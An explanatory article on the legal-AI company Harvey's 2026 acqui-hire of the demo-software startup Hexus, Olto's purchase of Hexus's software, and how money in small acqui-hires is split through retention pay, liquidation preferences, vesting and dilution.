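# Harvey's acquisition of Hexus

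## Harvey and Hexus before the deal

Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI software to lawyers, announced on January 21, 2026, that the team of Hexus, a small startup, was joining it. Hexus made software for producing product demos and user guides. The deal was Harvey's first acquisition, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey acquires Hexus and says ‘we are open to more intentional acquisitions’*. Harvey (2026) gave no price.

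An acqui-hire is an acquisition that a buyer makes mainly to hire the target's staff, not to own its product. The trade publication Artificial Lawyer used the term in its headline, *Harvey ‘Acqui-hires’ Hexus for ‘Incredible Technical Experience’*. The term seems to fit, since another company, Olto, took over Hexus's technology in March 2026 (Olto, 2026).

### Harvey

Winston Weinberg and Gabe Pereyra founded Harvey in 2022. Weinberg was a first-year lawyer at the Los Angeles firm O'Melveny & Myers, and Pereyra had been a research scientist at DeepMind and Meta. *Legal AI startup Harvey lands fresh $300 million in Sequoia-led round* (Goldman, 2025) describes their first product, an experimental chatbot that answered legal questions from Reddit. They built it on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had already opened to the public. They emailed the results to OpenAI and to its general counsel,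 a lawyer who they knew could judge the quality of the answers. They met with OpenAI's executives on July 4, and Harvey then became the OpenAI Startup Fund's first investment.

The founders also got to use GPT-4 well before the public did. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins, writing for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession in *Harvey's strategic evolution*, argue that this early look shaped the company. The usual advice to a startup was to pick one narrow task, such as drafting confidentiality agreements, and do it very well. Weinberg and Pereyra had seen that the model could manage many kinds of legal work passably, so they built a general assistant. (Roberts and Wilkins put the early access six months before ChatGPT came out, which would mean about May 2022. That is hard to square with a July meeting at OpenAI, and one of the dates is probably loose.)

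Harvey's first large customer was the international law firm Allen & Overy, which has since become A&O Shearman through a merger. Its lawyers began a trial in November 2022. By the time the firm published *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with Harvey* (2023), around 3,500 of them had put about 40,000 queries to the software. That is roughly eleven queries each over about three months, so most of them were probably trying it out rather than relying on it. The firm also said that one of its lawyers had to review the output carefully. Still, few young companies get a customer of that size to roll out their product across 43 offices, and Roberts and Wilkins think the arrangement taught Harvey early what stops a law firm from adopting AI. Much of the difficulty was confidentiality, because a firm may act for two competing companies and must never let one client's documents surface in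 work for the other. Harvey put its effort into isolated computing environments, controls for administrators and the separation of client matters.

A lawyer asks Harvey a question in ordinary language, often about a set of stored documents, and gets back an answer, an analysis or a draft. Allen & Overy listed contract analysis, litigation, regulatory compliance and due diligence (checking a company's contracts and liabilities before someone buys it) as uses. Storage became a large part of the product. Pereyra and Weinberg (2025) wrote in *Harvey's Three Year Anniversary* that active files in Harvey had grown from 268,000 to 9.75 million in a year.

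Harvey uses language models from other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It adds data and workflows that lawyers design, and it can adapt its product to a firm's private documents, as Sternlicht (2025) reported in *Harvey raises $300 million at $5 billion valuation*. Critics dismissed companies of this type as "GPT wrappers", meaning thin products built on another company's model. Weinberg replied that Harvey employed lawyers from large firms and large companies who told its engineers, section by section, how to make a given legal document. About 18% of the staff were lawyers in June 2025. Outsiders have trouble judging who is right because Harvey sells only to organisations, so individuals can't sign up for a month to try it. Roberts and Wilkins, who side with Harvey, acknowledge that neither of them has used it.

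By the time of the Hexus deal, Harvey's product did more than answer a single lawyer's questions. In December 2025 Harvey launched Shared Spaces, where a law firm and its client can work on the same drafts and share playbooks, which are a firm's written rules for handling a type of work. In January 2026 it said it was building Memory, a feature to carry a lawyer's preferences, precedents and matter details from one task to the next.

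Shared Spaces suited Harvey's two groups of customers. Harvey first sold to law firms and then also to in-house legal teams, the lawyers a company employs to do its own legal work. By late 2025, its customers included the in-house teams of Walmart, the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, the investment firm KKR and the accounting firm PwC. Harvey assigned the people from Hexus to the in-house part of its business.

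Coverage of Harvey repeatedly cites two measures of its size, annual recurring revenue (ARR) and valuation. ARR is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at a given date, so a customer that signs up at $10,000 a month immediately adds $120,000. A valuation is the value of a whole company implied by the price investors pay for new shares. If investors pay $160 million for 2% of a company, they value it at $8 billion.

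Harvey raised money three times in 2025, and Legal IT Insider's *Harvey raises $160m at $8bn valuation + launches Shared Spaces* (2025) lists all three rounds. The table shows them with the nearest figures for ARR and customers.

| Round | Raised | Lead investors | Valuation | ARR, nearest figure | Customers, nearest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $300 million | Sequoia | $3 billion | over $50 million (February 2025) | 235 (end of 2024) |
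| June 2025 | $300 million | Kleiner Perkins and Coatue | $5 billion | over $100 million (August 2025) | 337 (June 2025) |
| December 2025 | $160 million | Andreessen Horowitz | $8 billion | $190 million (January 2026) | 1,000 (January 2026) |

The three rounds add up to $760 million, which matches the ABA Journal's total. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that represented Harvey in the December round, confirms the round's size and the $8 billion valuation. The $190 million ARR figure comes from Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Hits $190m ARR + Building ‘Memory’ Personalisation* (2026), published on January 8, two weeks before the Hexus announcement. The ARR and customer counts are Harvey's own figures.

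Harvey's ARR grew faster than its valuation over the year. Investors paid close to 60 times ARR in February, and the December price was about 42 times the ARR figure Harvey gave a month later. Both multiples were high by most standards. Weinberg said in December that much of the new money would go toward expanding into other countries and hiring there, and that building models for particular firms would take a lot of research and computing power.

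Harvey said it had more than 1,000 customers in 60 countries when it announced the Hexus deal. It had a staff of 350 the previous August. The company continued to grow after the announcement, and investors valued it at $11 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026).

### Hexus

Hexus was tiny compared with Harvey. Sakshi Pratap, its founder and chief executive, had been an engineer at Google, Oracle and, according to Artificial Lawyer, Walmart. The notes to *Hexus* (2024), The Baking Soda Podcast's interview with Pratap, also list the startup Stairwell. Harvey's announcement named one other person, Kunal Baweja, an engineer who had worked at X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit.

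Accounts differ a little on who founded Hexus. Harvey credits Pratap with starting the company. Artificial Lawyer describes Baweja as one of the "founding engineers", a title that startups normally give to early employees. The designer Shambhavi Mahajan introduced herself as co-founder when Hexus presented its product publicly in 2024. Two engineers and a product marketer also talked about their work that day, so the team then had at least five members besides Baweja.

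Hexus's backers were Pear VC and Liquid 2, venture capital firms that invest in very young companies. Artificial Lawyer wrote that Hexus was "understood" to have raised $1.6 million. *Hexus*, a page on the data site vcbacked.co, gives the same total and dates it to a pre-seed round, the earliest kind of outside funding, in November 2023. Neither source cites a statement by Hexus or its investors, and one may have drawn on the other, so the figure is likely but not certain. If it is right, Harvey raised 475 times as much in 2025 alone.

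Hexus's product was more than two years old when Harvey acquired the company. Users were already reviewing it in early September 2023, judging by the dated comments in ExtPose's *Hexus*. That December, the company released ChatGPT Wrapped, a free novelty that summarized people's year of conversations with ChatGPT. The product's main public launch was on August 22, 2024, according to Innolope, on Product Hunt, a website where startups show new products to early users.

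Hexus was aimed at companies that sell software to other businesses. Their marketing and customer-support teams used it to teach customers, and their sales teams used it to show the product to buyers. Hexus offered paid plans and a free plan limited to three recordings. The Chrome Web Store listing, *Hexus*, shows 686 users for the browser extension, in a version dated October 2025. This is a poor count of customers, because one employee with the extension could make demos for a whole company, and viewers didn't need to install it. But it suggests the product had not yet spread widely.

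### How the software worked

Hexus was best known for interactive demos, clickable copies of a software product that prospective buyers can try without an account. Making one by hand means taking screenshots, writing captions, perhaps recording a video, and then writing the same instructions again for the help pages. All of it goes out of date when the product changes. In the comments on *Hexus AI*, Ali's launch post on Product Hunt, Pratap described juggling several tools to redo this material at every release. Hexus tried to produce all of this material from one recording.

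For example, customers of a payroll software company might keep writing in to ask how to reset a password. A support worker could install the Hexus extension in Chrome, press "Start Capture" and reset a password by clicking "Forgot password", typing an email address, opening the link that arrives, and typing and saving a new password. The extension records the screens, clicks and typing, as Hexus explained in its guide for new users.

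When the worker stops, the software turns the recording into a tour, in this case with five steps. Each step shows a screen with a caption, such as "Click Forgot password". The AI drafts the caption, and the worker can rewrite it.

The worker can then edit the guide one step at a time. If they opened the wrong menu while recording, they can delete that step without recording again. If the payroll company later moves the reset button, they can replace the one step that shows it and keep the other four. The worker can also set how long each step stays on screen. Pratap pointed to this setting in Ali's thread when a visitor complained that the demo on Hexus's website moved too fast to follow.

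The finished steps can become an interactive demo, in which the customer clicks through the reset on a copy of the screens, or a video, a written guide for the help pages, or a blog post. The worker can send a link to the demo or put it inside existing documentation. In GitBook, a service that hosts such documentation, pasting the Hexus link makes the demo appear on the page, according to GitBook's *Hexus*. A company with many demos could collect them on one searchable page, a "demo center", where viewers could jump to a particular step. Hexus counted views, visitors, conversions and how many viewers finished, so the payroll company could check whether people reached the end of its guide.

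Hexus could also add an AI voiceover to a video, so nobody at the payroll company would have to record a narration. An on-screen avatar could accompany the voice. Mahajan, answering a question about voiceovers in Ali's thread, said that Hexus was available in 11 languages.

Data masking hides or replaces private information on the screen. Without it, the support worker's recording would show a real email address, and a demo of the payroll screens would show people's salaries, which would be much worse to publish. Hexus let users change the contents of a web page before or during a recording, or during a live call with a customer.

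The important feature for personalization was that Hexus could copy a page's HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page, as well as take screenshots. The copy was a working imitation of the web application, and its text was easier to change than text in a screenshot. A salesperson could change the colours, translate the labels or insert a prospective customer's name, and send each buyer a different version. When asked in Ali's thread how Hexus compared with Arcade, a rival demo tool, Mahajan highlighted the ability to show the right demo to the right group of customers. Hexus also used the technique on its own website. On launch day, visitors from Product Hunt saw a page with Product Hunt's cat mascot, and everyone else saw the regular page.

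When a visitor to the launch page asked for early figures, Mahajan replied in Ali's thread that customers were saving about 90% of the time they spent making and maintaining content and seeing 3 to 5 times more engagement with Hexus demos. Hexus does not seem to have published a method for either number. Mahajan did not say how many customers the company had measured, what it counted as engagement, or what it compared the demos with. An interactive demo might easily get five times the clicks of a static page, which has nothing to click, without anyone learning more from it. The time saving is plausible for a team that used to write every guide by hand, but both numbers are a seller's claims on launch day and are weak evidence of how well the product worked.

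In the same thread, a user reported recording a task and seeing the counter reach five steps, then finding no steps in the preview or the editor. The user could not tell whether the software was broken or just too hard to understand. Mahajan replied that she would get in touch separately to show how to make a demo, and the public exchange ends there. One report does not show how often recordings failed, and other customers in the thread praised the product, including one who already used it with AI voiceover for a live business. But everything else in Hexus depended on recording, so a fault there, or a screen confusing enough to look like one, would have driven away new users at their first attempt.

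Hexus was still adding products shortly before the deal. Around December 2025 it released Hexus Pages, a tool for making landing pages, the web pages that visitors reach from an advertisement or link and that usually prompt them to do one thing, such as book a call. The software turned an idea, a written prompt, an existing web address or the product itself into an interactive page with the company's branding. Pratap promoted it on Product Hunt as needing no developers and no waiting for designers. About a month earlier, Pratap had asked other founders there how long their teams took to make a landing page, after hearing answers ranging from a day to two weeks.

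## Who got Hexus's people and who got its software

Hexus's engineers went to Harvey, while its software and customers went to Olto, another San Francisco startup that makes tools for product demos. The two companies announced their deals seven weeks apart, and neither gave a price or mentioned the other. How the deals were related is still not public, so it is unclear whether Harvey, Olto or both paid Hexus's investors.

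### The people

In its January 21 post, Harvey wrote first that Hexus was joining and then that the Hexus team was joining. It didn't use the word "acquisition". Siva Gurumurthy, Harvey's chief technology officer, listed the four cities where Harvey was hiring engineers (San Francisco, New York, Toronto and Bengaluru) and then welcomed Pratap and Baweja. Harvey didn't say what would happen to the demo software or the companies using it.

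Artificial Lawyer reported that four people would join Harvey, two in San Francisco and two more in India the next month. It didn't say who would go where, but Pratap and Baweja are probably the San Francisco pair, since Harvey named only those two and mentioned only its San Francisco office. Harvey's chief operating officer, Katie Burke, gave the India report some support when she told Legal IT Insider that the deal was a chance to build talent in both San Francisco and India, where Harvey had opened its Bengaluru office the year before. Because Artificial Lawyer was describing a plan, its report is stronger evidence that the four had agreed to join than that they all did.

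Four is fewer than the total number of people who had worked at Hexus at some point, which was at least six. Harvey's post and both trade reports don't mention Mahajan, the co-founder at the 2024 launch. Mahajan could be one of the two unnamed people in India, or could have left Hexus long before. The difference would matter financially, because a shareholder who doesn't take a job with the buyer gets none of the salaries and bonuses it offers, and is paid only if some of the money goes to shareholders.

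The move was apparently complete by March 5, when Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised Harvey on the deal, wrote that Hexus had joined the Harvey organisation. The same notice covered Harvey's acquisition of Lume, a startup whose AI software connects customers' systems to one another. Latham listed five lawyers for the two deals together, four from its group for young companies and one who advised on intellectual property.

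### The software

A week later, on March 12, Olto (2026) announced that it had acquired Hexus's core technology, intellectual property, product roadmap, full source code and infrastructure. Infrastructure normally means the servers and accounts that run the product, and here it presumably includes the demos that customers had stored. Olto also sent readers to hexus.ai for more information, so it seems to have taken over the web address.

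The roadmap is the list of features that Hexus planned to build. Some of the ideas came from customer reviews on G2, a site where people rate business software. One customer wanted Hexus to automatically notify other programs when something happened in a demo. Another wanted direct access for its own software, and a third wanted links to the databases that sales teams use to track customers. A roadmap is worth less without the people who were going to build it, and at least four of them were now at Harvey. Olto named nobody from Hexus in its release. It invited customers to write to "the team" at hexus@olto.com but didn't say whether anyone on that team had worked at Hexus.

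Olto already had its own demo product. Salespeople using Hexus usually showed a recorded copy of an application. Salespeople using Olto show the real application, while a browser extension covers the data on the screen with invented data that suits the buyer, such as patients' names for a hospital or account holders' names for a bank. One customer, a manager of sales demonstrations, wrote on G2 that building a set of demo data by hand could take 25 to 50 hours and that Olto did it in seconds. The customer also complained that the screen could look glitchy if the presenter clicked too fast.

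Kintan Brahmbhatt, Olto's co-founder and chief executive, presented Hexus as supplying what Olto lacked. Olto handled the live call, and Hexus would add the videos buyers watch beforehand, the clickable tour a salesperson leaves behind, and the guides new customers need afterwards. But Olto had advertised its own interactive product tours when it announced its first funding, and customers were describing them on G2 in 2025. So Olto bought a second tour product, along with videos and how-to guides that were probably newer to it.

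Olto also bought users. The Chrome Web Store shows 791 users for the Hexus extension, more than eight times the 92 shown in *Olto*, its listing for the buyer's own extension. Neither number is a count of customers. Olto also sells to specialist sales staff, and even a large company has few of them.

Olto was a small company too. It had raised $5.1 million in a pre-seed round led by the venture capital firms Nexus Venture Partners and The General Partnership. Unless it had raised more since, it couldn't have paid more than a few million dollars in cash for Hexus's software without using up its money. It may have paid partly or wholly in shares. It may also have paid very little, because a small software product whose engineers have just left doesn't attract many bidders and loses value each month it isn't maintained.

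### The customers

Olto told Hexus's customers that "nothing changes". They wouldn't have to switch platforms or remake their demos, and their existing setups and connections to other software would keep working. Brahmbhatt called Olto the steward of Hexus's product and customers, which suggests that Olto got the customer contracts as well as the code.

By then 50 days had passed since Harvey's announcement. Hexus's customers could read in January that its founder was leaving to work on legal software, but Harvey did not say in its post whether the demos in their help pages would stay online. Hexus may have written to its customers privately, but the first public reassurance came from Olto.

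The promise about the software held through the spring. The extension is still listed under the Hexus name, with Olto's support address in place of the old contact. It received an update on April 15, 2026, about five weeks after the announcement. The listing doesn't show what changed, so the update could have been a new feature or routine upkeep. The number of users rose by about 15% from the 686 shown with the October 2025 version, which rules out a rush to uninstall it.

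Support is harder to carry over. G2's *Olto Reviews* includes 14 reviews of Hexus from June 2024 to December 2025, and 11 of them praise the team or its support. A co-founder of two AI companies reported getting answers within minutes. The head of a company that tests job applicants' skills liked how fast the team fixed small bugs. In April 2025 a motion designer, whose employer was just starting to use Hexus, wrote that Pratap was personally handling the work and thanked her by name. Reviews on such sites lean favourable, but these customers consistently valued the same things, including quick access to a handful of people. Pratap now works for Harvey, so the customers who dealt with her have lost that contact. Olto's own customers also praise its support, so the service may still be good.

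Olto's page now includes those 14 reviews among its 31, which have an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. Nearly half of the reviews behind that rating are therefore about a product Olto didn't make. In one from July 2025, the question "What do you like best about Olto?" is followed by an answer praising the free version of Hexus. The latest review that names Hexus is from December 29, 2025, before either deal, so the page doesn't show how Hexus's customers have fared since the deals.

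Olto also became responsible for customers' recordings. Some customers had chosen Hexus because their screens showed sensitive information. One product marketer used it to replace real customers' names, email addresses and IP addresses before recording a video. A business that had checked Hexus's security before letting it record such screens would have had reason to check Olto's too. Olto advertises outside security audits of its own product but didn't mention them in the Hexus release.

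Olto promised "long-term support" but didn't say for how long. It now owns two tools that make interactive tours, and software companies in that position often merge the two eventually. Customers would then have to make the migration Olto told them they could avoid. There's no sign yet that Olto plans this.

### Two ways the deals could fit together

Olto's purchase looks like an asset sale, in which a company sells things it owns, such as code and contracts, instead of its shares. The buyer and seller agree on a list of what changes hands, and anything else stays with the seller, usually including its debts. Olto described what it got in this way, as a list of parts. The seller's identity is less clear.

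Harvey could have bought the whole company by paying Hexus's shareholders for their shares. It would then have owned everything in Hexus, including the engineers' employment contracts, the code, the customers and any debts. Harvey had no use for a demo tool, so some weeks later it would have sold the software to Olto and received the payment itself.

Harvey could also have hired the engineers without buying the company. Hexus would have kept its shareholders, product and customers, but would have had almost no staff to look after the product and customers. Hexus itself would then have sold the product to Olto and used the money to pay its debts, with the rest left for shareholders. In such deals the new employer often also pays the startup in return for a promise not to sue over the departures. Without such a payment, Harvey's money would have gone only to the people it hired.

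Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose Harvey spent $4 million and Olto spent $1 million.

| | Harvey bought the company | Harvey hired the team |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's $4 million goes to | Hexus's shareholders | the four engineers, as pay |
| Olto's $1 million goes to | Harvey | Hexus, then its creditors and shareholders |
| Hexus's shareholders receive | $4 million | at most $1 million |
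| Harvey's net cost | $3 million | $4 million |

If Harvey only hired the team, the shareholders in this example would receive less than the $1.6 million that investors reportedly put in. Pratap would do well either way, as a shareholder or as an employee, but an investor such as Pear VC would care a great deal which kind of deal it was. In practice the two kinds also overlap, since a buyer often pays part of the price as bonuses to staff who stay.

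The best evidence that Harvey bought the company is that Latham and Weinberg, who were both in a position to know, called the deal an "acquisition", Weinberg when he spoke to Legal IT Insider. But people in the technology industry also use that word for deals that are mostly about hiring. Latham's notice was also publicity, and it repeats Harvey's sentence about in-house legal teams almost word for word, so Latham may not have chosen its terms with much legal precision.

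Latham's other details fit both versions. Harvey would have wanted an intellectual property lawyer either to check that Hexus owned its code, if it was buying the whole company, or to make sure the engineers could reuse what they had learned, if it was only hiring them. The lawyer may also have worked mainly on the Lume deal. Latham added that the two deals would expand Harvey's customer base, which is odd for Hexus, because its customers went to Olto a week later. Perhaps Latham was thinking of Lume, or meant that better engineers would help Harvey sell more.

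Harvey's emphasis on the team mildly suggests that Harvey was not the seller. So does Olto's failure to mention Harvey, since naming a partner worth $8 billion could have brought Olto some attention. But sellers often ask buyers to keep quiet, so the omission is weak evidence. It is also possible, though less likely, that Olto bought Hexus's shares after the engineers had left and so got the company itself.

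It seems somewhat more likely that Harvey bought the company, but the public record doesn't settle it. A notice telling customers that their contracts had a new owner would probably name the seller, and a recorded transfer of the Hexus trademark might too, if the company had registered one.

### The $950 million report

WebProNews, an online business publication, gave a very different account that isn't credible. It reported that Harvey paid $950 million for a rival in contract management software, which stores a company's contracts and tracks their deadlines and renewals.

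The story is wrong about Hexus's product. G2 has merged Hexus's reviews into its page for Olto, which it lists under demo automation. The 14 reviewers of Hexus include marketers, support managers and startup founders, and none of them mentions managing contracts. Hexus didn't compete with Harvey. The story also can't be a confused account of an earlier acquisition by Harvey, because Hexus was Harvey's first.

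A price of $950 million doesn't fit the company. It comes to $237.5 million for each of the four people who were due to move, and is nearly 600 times the $1.6 million that Hexus had reportedly raised. Nobody described Hexus's engineers as the kind of famous AI researchers for whom investors sometimes pay enormous sums. Legal IT Insider called Hexus "a very small company" and attributed the wide interest in the deal to its being Harvey's first acquisition, though a price close to a billion dollars would have explained that interest much better.

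Harvey would also have struggled to pay $950 million. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, calculated that the company had raised a little over $1.5 billion since 2022. Roughly $1 billion of that came before the $550 million round announced that September, and some of it arrived only in March 2026, after the Hexus deal. Paying in cash would have taken about all the money Harvey had raised by then, including what it had already spent on staff and computing. The price would have equaled five years of revenue at the rate Harvey gave that January. Harvey could have paid in shares instead, but at its $8 billion valuation that would have meant giving up about 12% of the company for a business it didn't describe as owning any technology it wanted.

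Seven weeks after the supposed $950 million purchase, Olto, a startup with $5.1 million in known funding, had bought Hexus's code, intellectual property and product plans. If the story were true, Harvey would have given up nearly everything it had paid for except the four engineers.

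## How the money in a small acqui-hire is divided

No reliable source gives a price or payment terms for Hexus, but small acqui-hires follow a fairly standard pattern. The examples below show who gains and loses from it. Their amounts are made up, except for Hexus's reported $1.6 million in funding, Harvey's funding rounds and figures from named sources.

### Payment for shares and retention pay

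A buyer can pay for a startup's shares, and it can pay the staff to stay. The money for shares goes to all shareholders, including investors and former employees who kept their shares. Retention pay goes to staff who take jobs with the buyer, as cash or shares they receive only if they stay for a set time. Mondaq's *Acqui-hiring* describes this as a two-tier price. Investors and staff who don't move to the buyer typically get no retention pay, and the buyer can pay less up front.

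A large part of the money usually goes to retaining employees. As a result, investors often get little back or lose money, according to *What is an acquihire?*, a guide from Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises startups.

Buyers often calculate the price per person. Cooley GO's *Acqui-hire basics*, a guide for sellers by the law firm Cooley, put the going rate in 2022 at a few hundred thousand to two million dollars per person. For the four people from Hexus, that would be roughly $1 million to $8 million. The range is too wide and too old to estimate what Harvey paid, but a price of a few million dollars would have been ordinary.

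*The Complete Guide to Acquihires* (Blackwood and Ferguson, 2022) gives a sample deal for a team of ten engineers. The buyer pays the startup $200,000 for each engineer who accepts a job, up to $2 million. The startup uses $100,000 to repay a loan from friends and family and $50,000 to close itself down. If all ten engineers accept, shareholders divide the remaining $1.85 million, and each refusal costs them $200,000. The engineers get another $1 million in retention pay over four years, on top of their salaries.

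Blackwood and Ferguson wrote their guide for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that later led Harvey's December 2025 funding round. They advise against buying a startup's shares, because the buyer would also take on its debts and any hidden legal problems. They prefer that the buyer purchase only the intellectual property, or license it and get a promise from the startup not to sue. Otherwise someone else could buy the code and accuse the engineers of reusing it in their new jobs.

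The 2022 guide's advice makes it slightly less likely that Harvey bought all of Hexus, but a general guide is weak evidence about a particular deal.

### Why the parties want different splits

Buyers like retention pay because they keep the money if employees leave early. It may also lower their taxes, because a company can usually deduct pay, including pay in shares, from its taxable profit, but not the price of another company's shares. Fortune's *Startup investors may request acqui-hire protections* (2012) argued that the government was in effect paying for a sizable part of these deals. A buyer without taxable profits gets less from the deduction, at least at first.

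Investors receive nothing from retention pay, so they want more of the money to go to shares, and they have some power to insist on it. Cooley GO's *What to know before acquihiring a team* warns buyers that a startup's investors will probably have to approve the deal and may prefer to keep the company independent in the hope of a better sale later. Getting their approval may require paying them more or less than they invested.

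Founders have reasons to want both retention pay and money for their shares. They don't have to share retention pay with investors, but they could lose it by quitting or, depending on the contract, by being fired. Money for their shares is safer if they receive it when the deal closes. It may also be taxed at a lower rate in the US, which generally treats retention pay as wages and profit on shares as a capital gain. Founders often sit on the board that approves the sale. Wilson Sonsini tells directors to be especially careful when they stand to get jobs and pay from the buyer, because they owe a duty to the other shareholders.

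Shareholders can end up funding retention pay even when it appears to come from the buyer. The Venture Alley's *Muddy employee incentive issues in a disappointing exit* (2014) describes two ways to pay employees out of money that would otherwise go to shareholders. The startup's board can set aside part of the sale price for employees, or the buyer can promise employees retention pay and offer less for the company.

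California law generally lets engineers leave one employer for another, so a buyer could hire a startup's engineers without paying its investors. Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, interviewed entrepreneurs, investors, lawyers and buyers' representatives and concluded that investors get paid mainly for social reasons. Engineers who walk out on their investors may have trouble raising money for their next company. Coyle also mentioned loyalty to people who had believed in the founders, in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012).

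Economists have suggested that a buyer may also acquire a startup to avoid paying its workers higher wages. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke in which people enjoy working at a startup and would want higher wages to give that up. A buyer that hires them one by one has to pay those wages, but a buyer that acquires their employer may not, so it can pay the shareholders and still be better off. The model depends on the workers having few other good offers, which probably isn't true of software engineers in San Francisco who work with AI.

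Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for dividing the money, but they predicted that investors would come to expect their original investment back. That seems to have been optimistic for small deals. Cooley's guide for sellers reports that investors get back less than they invested in many small deals, and Heavybit, an investment firm, says they usually get back between nothing and their original investment. Prompt AI's investors, for example, reportedly didn't recover all their money after Apple hired its team in 2025. Investors did well in some much larger deals, such as Microsoft's with Inflection, but those buyers were also paying to use valuable AI technology.

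### Vesting

Vesting is the process by which an employee gradually earns the right to keep promised shares or cash. A common schedule lasts four years, with nothing vesting until the first anniversary, called the "cliff". A quarter vests then, and the rest vests in equal monthly parts over the next three years.

Suppose a startup engineer is offered $400,000 in retention pay on this schedule. An engineer who leaves after 11 months gets none of it, and one who leaves after 18 months keeps $150,000. Getting the full amount requires staying four years. DLA Piper, another law firm, notes that buyers can also tie retention pay to milestones, such as finishing a product.

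Vesting can also apply to the payment for shares. Cooley's guide for buyers describes deals in which founders exchange their shares for the buyer's and then have to earn some or all of the new shares by staying. A founder might sell a stake for $1 million, receive $400,000 at closing and earn the other $600,000 by staying for the next few years. The full $1 million is nominally the price of the shares, but the $600,000 works like retention pay. This is one reason the price of an acqui-hire can be misleading when one is announced.

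### What the investors would get

After creditors are paid, shareholders divide their part of the money according to the liquidation preference. This is an investor's right to get a set amount back before ordinary shareholders, such as founders and employees, receive anything from a sale.

Hexus reportedly raised $1.6 million. Suppose its investors got 15% of the company for that money and, in a sale, can take either their money back or 15% of the proceeds, whichever is more. Software companies that raised seed rounds in the first half of 2026 sold a median of 18% and raised a median of $4.1 million, according to Carta, which keeps shareholder records for startups. Many very early investors hold a contract for future shares instead of actual shares, but the standard contract gives them a similar choice in a sale.

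| Shareholders receive in total | Investors take | Everyone else gets | Investors' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | nothing | 100% |
| $3 million | $1.6 million | $1.4 million | 53% |
| $10.7 million | $1.6 million | $9.1 million | 15% |
| $12 million | $1.8 million | $10.2 million | 15% |

If the company sells for $3 million, 15% is only $450,000, so the investors take their $1.6 million back. If it sells for $12 million, they take their 15%, which is $1.8 million. The break-even price is $1.6 million / 0.15, or about $10.7 million. That is also the company's valuation when they invested, so they do better with their percentage only if it sells for more than that. Had they bought 18% for the same amount, the break-even price would be about $8.9 million.

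The investors get the same amount at any price between $1.6 million and $10.7 million. They would fight hard over the first $1.6 million but have no direct financial reason to care how the buyer divides the rest. The effect is visible when a buyer has a fixed budget of $5 million and varies how much of it goes to shares.

| | $1 million for shares | $3 million for shares | $5 million for shares |
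|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | $1 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Founders and other ordinary shareholders | nothing | $1.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Staff who stay, as retention pay | $4 million | $2 million | nothing |

The investors would object to the $1 million version but have no reason to prefer $5 million to $3 million. The $5 million payment would matter most to an ordinary shareholder who wasn't joining the buyer, such as a co-founder who had already left. That person gets nothing in the first version. The buyer would prefer to put as little as possible into shares, so an obvious compromise is a deal that just repays the investors. Everyone else's reward would then depend on working for the buyer.

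Different terms could change these results a lot. Some investors negotiate the right to get back twice what they put in, which would let Hexus's investors claim up to $3.2 million and take the whole $3 million. Farrell Fritz's *Protecting Management from a Liquidation Preference Overhang* gives a larger example, in which investors can claim $50 million from a company worth $40 million. The founders' shares are then essentially worthless, which gives the founders little reason to work hard for a sale.

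### If Harvey paid in shares

A buyer can pay in cash, its own shares, or both, and for Hexus's team the form of payment could have mattered as much as how it was split. If Harvey had granted the team $1 million in shares in January 2026 at its $8 billion valuation, the team would have received 0.0125% of Harvey.

Harvey's valuation later rose to $15.5 billion, but it sold new shares along the way, so the same number of shares became a smaller part of the company. This is called dilution. In March it raised $200 million at $11 billion. If that valuation included the new money, the new shares made up 1.8% of the company, and the team's stake shrank by the same proportion. In September Harvey raised $550 million at $15.5 billion, which reduced the stake by another 3.5%. The whole calculation is:

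$1 million × (15.5 / 8) × (1 − 0.2 / 11) × (1 − 0.55 / 15.5) ≈ $1.83 million

Without dilution, the grant would be worth $1.94 million. The September valuation probably included the new money, because *Harvey Targets $15.5 Billion Valuation as Revenue Surges Past $350 Million* (PYMNTS, 2026) described the proposed valuation that way in August, when the round was expected to be $500 million. *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a slightly higher valuation, at which the grant would be worth about $1.85 million after dilution.

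The calculation also leaves out any other shares Harvey issued, for example to new employees or to pay for later acquisitions. If those added up to 5% of the company, the grant would be worth about $1.74 million.

A bigger problem is that it treats all Harvey shares as equal. Investors' shares normally carry a liquidation preference that employees' shares lack, so employees' shares are usually worth less. *A Founder's Guide to Unicorn Creation* (Bartlett, 2023) examines the common claim that such preferences make startups' headline valuations unreliable. The difference would matter most if Harvey later sold for a disappointing price. If Harvey did very well, investors would normally convert their shares into ordinary ones, and the difference would disappear.

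The team couldn't necessarily spend any of this money, either. On the usual four-year schedule, nothing would vest until January 2027, when the first quarter of the shares would be worth about $460,000 at the September price. Harvey's shares also don't trade on a stock exchange. But the higher price would give the team a stronger reason to stay, because someone who left just before the first anniversary would now give up $1.83 million instead of $1 million.

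If Hexus's investors got their $1.6 million back in Harvey shares instead of cash, those shares would have been worth about $2.9 million by September, on the same assumptions.

### Whether acquired staff stay

Research suggests that acquired staff leave sooner than people who applied for their jobs. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US Census records to study 3,700 acquisitions of young technology companies between 1990 and 2011. It compared about 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million ordinary hires who joined the same buyers in the same years and were similar in pay, age and gender.

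By the year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers had left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap of about 22 percentage points narrowed to 14 a year later and 9 the year after that, by which time more than half of the ordinary hires had left too. Kim counted only acquired workers who stayed with the buyer for at least two quarters, so immediate job losses don't explain the result, but the records don't distinguish later firings from resignations.

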